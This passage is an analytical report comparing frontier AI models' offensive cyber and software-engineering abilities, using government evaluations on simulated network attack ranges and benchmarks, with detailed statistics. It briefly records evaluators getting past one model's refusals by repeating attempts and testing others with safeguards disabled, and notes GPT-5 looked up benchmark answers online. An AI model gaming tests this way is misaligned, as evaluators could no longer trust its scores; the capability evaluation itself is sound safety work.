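|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 of 10† | At most 16† | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10† | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

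Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, but most of that lead comes from its three complete attempts. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three completions account for 96 of those (3 × 32), which leaves 124 for the other seven, or 17.7 each. When Mythos Preview failed, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 did on average. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview because it leaves out that model's best attempts. Still, the average alone makes progress look steadier than it was.

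The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the first in three of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to establish an improvement. If the two were equally good, chance would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, where it had all three successes. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there and the two were equally good, this would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

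AISI noted that its estimate of leading models' abilities can change with a later version of the same model. A software score for one checkpoint may therefore not be comparable with a cyber score for another. GPT-5.5's result also changed, from 2 of 10 attempts in The Decoder's report to 3 of 10 in AISI's May post. The reason is unclear, but a difference of one attempt has little effect on the comparison with other models.

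The same two models made the jump in performance on both the narrow tasks and the ranges. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had the highest success rates on expert narrow tasks and were the first two models to complete The Last Ones. The results do not clearly show which of the two is better. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on expert tasks and the newer Mythos Preview was ahead on the range, but neither lead is large enough to rule out chance.

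### Why completions can jump when skill grows steadily

Small changes in reliability at each step lead to larger changes in the chance of finishing a long chain. The figures below are for a hypothetical model that has the same chance of success at every step and stops at its first failure. Its chance of finishing 32 steps is its chance of success per step raised to the 32nd power.

| Chance of success at each step | Finishes a 3-step task | Finishes a 32-step attack | Average steps completed out of 32 |
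|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 86% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 94% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 97% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% increases the chance of finishing by 8 percentage points on the short task and 33 on the long attack. The difference remains when these chances are converted to odds, which grow 2.7-fold on the short task and 4.6-fold on the long one.

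Real attacks are less regular, because some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again after a mistake. But one very hard step has a similar effect, because completions stay at zero until a model can get past it and may then rise quickly. In both cases, completions on a range can jump while the underlying skills improve gradually.

This makes the ranges hard to compare with ordinary software benchmarks, whose scores average over many shorter tasks. If cyber and software skills improved by the same amount, the software average might rise by a few points while completions of The Last Ones went from none to several.

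### Open-weight models fall further behind on the range

In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI also measured how many months the two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were behind in cyber. It counted the time between each open-weight model's release and the release of the closed model it matched, separately for the 70 narrow tasks and for The Last Ones.

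| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months† |

GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels, so its result does not depend on the easy ones. AISI's overall estimate of a lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model in cyber. Safeguards probably explain little of the lag, since AISI got past V4-Pro's refusals on some narrow tasks by repeating the attempts. According to AISI's summary, its joint assessment with CAISI that month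 also placed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, behind the leading closed American models.

Internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed, but the results on narrow tasks support this more strongly than those on the range. AISI treats range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, though results on its other ranges were broadly similar.

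On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI pointed out that such a record cannot show why it stalled. The model may have lacked the cyber skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a plan over such a long attack.

A similar problem had come up in April with the Cooling Tower range. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is not evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

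To test whether a model stalled because it lacked a skill or because the attack was too long, evaluators could start it at the step where it stalled and give it everything it should have gained by then. If it still failed, it probably lacked the skill for that step, but if it succeeded, the length of the attack was more likely the problem. AISI tried a small version of this in 2024, in experiments where people helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three unfinished cyber tasks.

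GLM-5.2's lag is about three months longer on AISI's cyber range than on its narrow cyber tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizons suggested that cyber was one to five months behind software, but the form of the tests alone could produce a gap of that size.

### Zero Energy

By December, AISI had built a much harder range called Zero Energy. The simulated company does commercially sensitive research and has separate systems for its offices, network management and research. The model's goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant an attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

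Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the range took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two OpenAI models did. The success counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

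| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The times measure how long the models ran, so they are not comparable with the 20 hours a human expert would need for The Last Ones.

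The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is very unlikely to be chance. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures in the 15 attempts would be Sol's is 1 in 455. Both Astra models completed every attempt, so we can no longer tell from completions which is better, though GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less per run.

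Several conditions limit what the result means for real networks:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as its paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), notes. The public versions may refuse the task.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A security team might have noticed an attack that went on for 15 or 43 hours.
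- A misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended. They still had no login details.
- AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Because of the misconfiguration, the result is evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, and much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. Sol probably ran on the same faulty network, and if so, the fault does not explain why the newer models did better.

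The models had no internet access, which made the test harder, and AISI expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

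Infosecurity Magazine also wrote that the Astra models are "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is plausible, but AISI's paper covers only the three OpenAI models. Using the two ranges to calculate how much cyber ability grew between April and December would require Mythos Preview's result on Zero Energy or the Astra models' results on The Last Ones.

Tests by Irregular, the security firm that helped AISI build its harder narrow tasks, give a better idea of how much GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks from planning to completion.

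| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in odds† |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5-fold |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9-fold |

Neither model solved any FrontierCyber challenge at the highest level, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did clearly better on these tests, but the success rate did not jump from zero to 100% as it did on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is a single network, and its difficulty happened to fall between the two models' abilities. A slightly easier or harder network could have shown a smaller jump, or none.

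### Is there a matching software test?

The posts listed on UK AISI's website up to late October 2026 include no software equivalent of a cyber range, and CAISI does not seem to have published one either. The April 2024 agent tests and UK AISI's Trends Report included some long software tasks, but both sets of results end before any model completed The Last Ones. METR's software tasks are the closest equivalent, but METR is not a government institute, and its 50% horizons are no longer reliable for the strongest models.

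AISI's May post presented the range results and METR's software trend together as further evidence that models can do more on their own. Both show rapid progress, but their rates cannot be compared because the software figure is a doubling time and the range figures count completed attempts.

The jump on the ranges therefore does not show whether cyber and software engineering skills improved at similar rates. If it came from better long-term planning, the same models should also have become much better at long software projects, but if it came from knowledge of how to attack networks, their software skills may have barely changed. Ordinary software benchmarks cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a small improvement on short tasks could accompany a large one on long tasks.

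The Zero Energy results give one hint of a link between cyber and software engineering skills. According to Help Net Security, AISI reported that the Astra models built or repaired their own tools during the attack, so the work involved some programming. How much the programming contributed is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol might have failed because it wrote worse tools or because it had worse ideas about what to try.

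A matching test would be a software project of about 20 hours, divided into about 30 stages, each dependent on the one before. Automatic checks would record how far a model got. AISI would need to test the same model checkpoints on this project as on The Last Ones, with the same number of attempts and the same token budget. It would also need several such projects and several ranges. With only one of each, a single unusually hard step could make one field appear to jump months before the other.

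## US benchmark scores for the same models in both fields

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four evaluations that tested the same named models on both cyber and software engineering. The two from 2026 cover seven models, whose scores on one cyber test and one software test have a correlation of about 0.97. This is the closest match between the fields in either institute's figures. However, the cyber scores match a second software test less closely than they match a science quiz, and CAISI has charted the growth of cyber ability but not of software engineering ability.

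### The tests

CAISI has used four cyber tests and three software tests. It now calls the older ones (Cybench, CVE-Bench and Breakpoint) "historical" benchmarks.

| Test | Field | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cyber | Solve 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions | Challenges solved |
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | Exploit publicly catalogued flaws in web applications | Flaws exploited |
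| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Solve 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges | Challenges solved |
| ExploitBench | Cyber | Build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Share of 16 "capability flags" captured per flaw |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Repair 489 reported faults in 12 open-source projects | Problems solved |
| Breakpoint | Software | Repair functions that the evaluators deliberately broke in real projects | Functions repaired |
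| PortBench | Software | Rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language | Highest share of hidden tests passed |

CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond (CTF-Archive) from challenges on a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. It also built PortBench, the only test in the table that it describes as non-public. Developers could have trained their models, on purpose or by accident, on SWE-bench problems or published solutions to old capture-the-flag challenges, but they should not have had access to PortBench.

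ExploitBench gives partial credit, whereas CTF-Archive gives none for an attack that almost works. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. ExploitBench's 16 flags range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and writing memory at will, to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. A model that always causes a crash but never gains control therefore still scores above zero.

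CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the SWE-bench score as the share of relevant test cases that the repaired code passes, whereas CAISI's May evaluation describes it as the share of tasks solved. The reported standard errors fit the second description. For a score of 81.0% on 489 problems, each scored as solved or unsolved, the standard error should be √(0.81 × 0.19 / 489), or 1.8 points, which matches CAISI's figure.

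The same simple scaffold ran CTF-Archive, PortBench and SWE-bench Verified. CAISI set the budgets in "weighted tokens":

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because a model rereads its earlier work at every step. An attempt with 200,000 tokens of output, 1 million of unique input and 20 million of total input would use 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. That is within the 1 million limit for CTF-Archive and PortBench but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified. AISI's limit counts ordinary tokens, so its 2.5 million is not simply 2.5 times CAISI's 1 million.

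### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the gaps between the best American model and DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three Chinese models, were widest in software engineering and cyber. NIST reported that the American model solved over 20% more tasks in both fields.

In December, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and six models from the DeepSeek evaluation. GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions that AISI also uses, is a control here because it involves no programming or hacking.

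| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 71.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the problems and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 led by 11.9 percentage points and solved 22% more problems. In cyber, the best American scores were 30.0 and 33.5 points higher than V3.1's. The American lead was large in both fields but, on these tests, much larger in cyber.

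CAISI did not calculate correlations, but the scores in the table give a correlation of 0.88 between SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench and 0.74 between SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. GPQA correlates less with both cyber tests, at 0.58 and 0.56. This is modest evidence that cyber and software have something in common beyond general ability.

The evidence that scores in the two fields match is only modest, because DeepSeek R1, the oldest model, came last or nearly last on every benchmark. Without R1, the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and CVE-Bench is still 0.85, but the one between SWE-bench Verified and Cybench falls to 0.45. One reason is that OpenAI's gpt-oss came second on Cybench but second from last on SWE-bench Verified. The Cybench scores are also flawed, since NIST found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online in a few cases.

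Scores on the two cyber tests, CVE-Bench and Cybench, have a correlation of 0.80, lower than the 0.88 between CVE-Bench and the software test. Kimi K2 Thinking beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 13.8 points on CVE-Bench but tied with it on Cybench. As with the joint tests of 2024, the choice of cyber test can matter as much as the choice between cyber and software.

### Seven models from 2026

By spring 2026 CAISI had moved to harder tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May, with scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tests. The evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed on 8 July and added Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives scores from both evaluations as percentages. Scores with a standard error come from the July evaluation. FrontierScience, a second science test, consists of olympiad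 problems in this table.

| Model | CTF-Archive (cyber) | ExploitBench (cyber) | PortBench (software) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | GPQA (science) | FrontierScience (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
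| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 79.5 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | – | 60 | 79 | 91 | 72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 74.5 ± 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 (imputed) | – | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | – | 41 | 73 | 87 | 74 |

It is reasonable to combine the reports because the budgets for CTF-Archive, PortBench and SWE-bench Verified did not change between May and July, and GPT-5.5's scores match once rounded. The models also seem to have been released within a few months of each other, so AI's improvement over time explains little of the pattern. The models differ mainly in size and developer.

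To find the correlation between CTF-Archive and PortBench, subtract each test's average (47.7 and 57.9) from its seven scores. Multiplying each model's two deviations and adding up the products gives 1,476.8. The squared deviations add up to 1,407.2 for CTF-Archive and 1,656.0 for PortBench, so

r = 1,476.8 / √(1,407.2 × 1,656.0) = 0.967

The next table shows the same calculation for all four tests that have scores for every model. The 95% intervals use Fisher's method, which assumes that the seven models are a random sample. They aren't, so the intervals are only a guide.

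| Test compared with CTF-Archive | Field | Correlation† | 95% interval† | Correlation without DeepSeek V4 Pro† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | 0.97 | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GPQA | Science | 0.87 | 0.33 to 0.98 | 0.91 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 0.75 | 0.00 to 0.96 | 0.69 |

Of the two software tests, PortBench is at the top and SWE-bench Verified is at the bottom. Both should be at the top if cyber ability simply followed software ability. Converting the scores to log odds changes little. PortBench stays at 0.97, GPQA rises to 0.89 and SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.71.

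### How much the 0.97 proves

The correlation is the same without DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose CTF-Archive score is imputed. The model attempted only some of the challenges, and CAISI estimated its score on the full set with item response theory, a statistical method explained below. If that estimate used V4 Pro's results on other tests, such as PortBench, it would have made the two scores artificially similar.

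The small number of models is a bigger problem, because the seven fall into three groups. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are at the top of both tests, the two Opus models are in the middle, and GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are at the bottom. The group averages are 68, 47 and 34 on CTF-Archive and 79, 60 and 42 on PortBench. The scores do not match within the groups. Subtracting each group's average from its members' scores leaves a correlation of about −0.4 between the two tests.

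That negative figure means little, since most differences within the groups could be chance. It does show that the 0.97 comes from the models falling into the same three tiers in both fields. An observer could have used a PortBench score to identify a model's tier in cyber, which is useful, but not to determine which of two models in the same tier was the better attacker.

The tiers could reflect general ability. Larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate when the models differ a lot in quality. GPQA's correlation of 0.87 gives an idea of how large this effect is. Under Williams's test, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, a gap as wide as that between 0.97 and 0.87 would occur by chance about 20% of the time. A gap as wide as PortBench's lead over SWE-bench Verified would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

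A partial correlation tests the general-ability explanation more directly. It removes from both scores whatever a straight-line relationship with GPQA would predict, then correlates what is left. GPQA has a correlation of 0.868 with CTF-Archive and 0.787 with PortBench, so the partial correlation is

(0.967 − 0.868 × 0.787) / √((1 − 0.868²)(1 − 0.787²)) = 0.93

Using FrontierScience instead gives 0.92. This suggests that CTF-Archive and PortBench share a great deal that science questions don't measure, but with only seven models, the 95% interval for the 0.93 runs from about 0.47 to 0.99. All seven models also score between 87% and 96% on GPQA, so adjusting for it can't remove much of the effect of general ability.

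The two tests may both measure how well a model handles long tasks with tools, rather than programming skill as such. Both use the same scaffold and the same budget of a million weighted tokens, whereas the model answers GPQA questions directly. Models that use tools well and keep track of a long task would do better at both tests. AISI's figures suggest the same explanation, since performance on self-replication tasks, which also take many steps, improved about as fast as performance on cyber and software tasks.

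### Software tests that disagree with each other

SWE-bench Verified also requires many steps and tools, yet it is the worst match for CTF-Archive. Much of the mismatch comes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 is 6.1 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 17.3 points behind on PortBench and 22.1 points behind on CTF-Archive. All three gaps are more than twice their combined standard errors. Someone trying to pick the stronger of the two models at capture-the-flag challenges would have chosen correctly using PortBench but not SWE-bench Verified.

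The choice of software test also matters when comparing successive versions of one model. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the SWE-bench score rose from 79% to 87.1%, a 1.8-fold increase in the odds of success. The score on PortBench, also a software test, rose by less than a point, while the score on CTF-Archive, a cyber test, rose by 2.4 points. Software ability therefore jumped ahead of cyber ability when measured by SWE-bench, but not when measured by PortBench.

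SWE-bench Verified may behave differently for several reasons. Its problems are public, so some scores may partly reflect training on them. Its budget is half as large, which could hurt models that need many tokens. CAISI notes that its own scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the system prompt, the scaffold and the budget. The tasks also differ, since repairing a mature project usually involves a small change in a large body of code, while porting a tool means building a whole program and checking it against the original. Porting may therefore be closer to a long attack.

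The correlation between PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, the other software test, is 0.82, which is lower than PortBench's correlation with a cyber test. Similarly, in 2025 the cyber test CVE-Bench agreed better with SWE-bench Verified than with Cybench, another cyber test. Two sets of seven models are too few to establish a rule, but in both sets the labels "cyber" and "software" are a poor guide to which scores agree.

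### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Of the two strongest models in the table, GPT-5.5 leads on CTF-Archive, and Mythos Preview leads on ExploitBench and both software tests.

| Test | Leader | Lead in points† | Combined standard error† |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| PortBench | Mythos Preview | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mythos Preview | 8.6 | 2.3 |

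GPT-5.5 solved 201 CTF-Archive challenges to the other model's 187, a gap that chance could explain, and the two models practically tied on PortBench. The scores are therefore only weak evidence of a conflict between the benchmarks, and the models could be equally good at both.

The printed errors for ExploitBench are probably too small, so Mythos Preview's lead is less certain than it appears at over ten times the combined error. The printed errors match a calculation in which CAISI made three attempts at each flaw and treated every flag as independent, which gives 41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 results and a standard error of √(0.572 × 0.428 / 1,968), or 1.1 points. But the flags are not independent, because a model that reaches arbitrary code execution will usually have captured many of the easier flags too. If a model always captured either all of a flaw's flags or none of them, the standard error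 would be about 7.8 points per model and 11 points for the difference. The actual errors lie between these two cases, and since both models attempted the same 41 flaws, Mythos Preview is probably better at this kind of attack.

Mythos Preview leads in software, and it also leads in cyber on ExploitBench, but neither model has a clear lead on CTF-Archive. AISI's cyber results were split in a similar way, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on expert narrow tasks and the newer Mythos Preview ahead on The Last Ones.

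ExploitBench scores exist for only four of the seven models. Among these, its correlation is 0.90 with PortBench, 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.78 with CTF-Archive. Four models are far too few to rely on, but again a cyber test correlates no better with the other cyber test than with the software tests. This may be partly because ExploitBench involves attacking V8, which requires a detailed understanding of one very large program. That is closer to a software engineer's daily work than solving a capture-the-flag puzzle is.

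### How CAISI combines scores into one ability

CAISI also condenses each model's results into a single number using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. IRT estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, so a school can use it to compare pupils who sat different exams. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough tasks overlap.

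CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model. A model i with ability θᵢ succeeds on a task j of difficulty δⱼ with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, θᵢ − δⱼ, so the chance of success is 50% when the two are equal. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results. The zero point is arbitrary because the odds depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties.

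CAISI's charts convert ability to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 400 points is a tenfold change in the odds. One unit of θ is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. The May evaluation describes the same scale as a threefold change for every 200 points, which matches after rounding because √10 is about 3.2.

CAISI published overall ratings for four models in May. Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher. On a task with a difficulty of 999, GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore 10^(261/400) = 4.5, which is a 4.5 / 5.5 = 82% chance. On a task 400 points harder, its odds are a tenth of that, 0.45, which is a 31% chance.

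| Model | Overall rating | Chance on a task of difficulty 999† | Chance on a task of difficulty 1,399† |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 82% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 50% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 24% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 19% | 2% |

CAISI chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well. The method assumes that each AI model has a single ability that applies equally to all tasks in the fit. According to the overall ratings, GPT-5.5's odds of success should be 4.5 times Opus 4.6's on every task, whether an attack, a repair or a mathematics problem. Calculated from the actual averages, the ratio is 2.8 on CTF-Archive, 2.4 on PortBench and only 1.1 on SWE-bench Verified.

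Averages over mixed tasks understate the ratio on single tasks, so 2.8 and 2.4 could be consistent with 4.5. A ratio of 1.1 would be consistent with 4.5 only if nearly all the SWE-bench problems were either very easy for both models or far too hard for both. It seems more likely that GPT-5.5's advantage over Opus 4.6 was smaller in the kind of work SWE-bench tests. A single overall rating hides this difference. It also can't be used as evidence that cyber and software ability are correlated, because the method assumes that they are.

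### GLM-5.2: level in cyber, behind in software

CAISI fits a separate statistical model to the cyber tests alone, so an AI model's cyber rating can differ from its overall rating. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. The overall rating includes the cyber tests, so the lag on the other tests was probably slightly longer than six months.

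GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 most on PortBench, where it scored 41.7% against 60%. CAISI did not print an error for Opus 4.6. If it was 4.0 points, as for Opus 4.8, the combined error is 6.0 points, and the 18.3-point gap is about three times that. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 "significantly lower" on this benchmark. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

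Two models with similar cyber ratings have quite different software scores. Opus 4.6 leads on CTF-Archive as well as in software, so the mismatch is smaller than those figures suggest. The table converts each gap into odds and into points on CAISI's scale. The conversion is rough because it uses average scores rather than results on individual tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Ratio of odds† | Gap in points† |
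|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 46% | 1.3 | 48 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | 79% | 1.2 | 37 |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 60% | 2.1 | 129 |

Opus 4.6 leads on all three benchmarks, but only its PortBench lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. A straight line fitted to the seven models predicts a PortBench score of about 49% for GLM-5.2 from its CTF-Archive score. The actual score is 7 points lower. This is the largest miss of the seven, but it is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to show that GLM-5.2 departs from the relationship between the two tests.

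Training on public material could explain why GLM-5.2 did relatively badly on the one private test. Its results on CTF-Archive and SWE-bench Verified would then overstate its ability, and PortBench would be the more accurate measure. Results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro give some support to this explanation. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported itself, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Yet V4 Pro did slightly better on PortBench than its cyber score would predict, so private software tests don't disadvantage Chinese models in general.

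Refusals could also explain why GLM-5.2 seems to have caught up with Opus 4.6 in cyber but not in software. For the July report, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. In May, it did not say whether it had done the same for Opus 4.6. If those safeguards blocked some of Opus 4.6's attacks, its cyber rating would be too low. AISI also found GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 level on its narrow cyber tasks, so at least the cyber half of the comparison doesn't depend on CAISI's tests alone.

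### Kimi K3: a cyber rating without a software score

On 23 July 2026 CAISI and AISI published their joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's latest model. Because of the way Moonshot AI's model was hosted, the institutes ran just a few tests, and NIST reported these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
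| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (32 steps) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier. The rise of about 3 points is more than three times the error printed in the first report. Either the institutes changed something in the set-up or the printed errors are too small, as the calculation for Mythos Preview suggested. The 76% for the leading American models is also far above Mythos Preview's 57%, so this group probably includes newer models. CAISI has not published software scores for such a group, so its figures can't be used to tell whether software ability rose along with cyber ability.

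The institutes estimated Kimi K3's cyber rating from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider confidence interval. Even a wide interval may not cover the main risk, that a model can be much better or worse at one kind of attack than at others. For example, Mythos Preview would be about 116 points ahead of GPT-5.5 if judged by average odds on ExploitBench alone, but about 39 points behind on CTF-Archive alone. The choice of benchmark moves their relative rating by 155 points, more than half of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the overall ratings.

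CAISI does not seem to have published any later scores in either field. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only item under "News and Updates" on the centre's page, CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The US scores therefore probably end with the seven-model table for now.

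### A cyber trend without a software trend

CAISI also has the data to study growth, since its IRT fit for overall ability covers 35 models. It charted overall ability over time in May, and charted overall and cyber ability separately on 8 July. The Kimi K3 assessment updated the cyber chart. None of the three publications has a chart of software ability alone, and CAISI does not seem to have published one elsewhere.

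The July charts show separate straight trend lines fitted to US and Chinese frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. A model counts as frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from the same country. CAISI gives no number for the slope of either line.

Even with both slopes, a reader could not work out the software trend, because the overall fit in July combined 15 benchmarks: four in cyber, three in software, five in science and knowledge, and three in mathematics. Part of any similarity between the cyber and overall lines arises because both use the cyber benchmarks.

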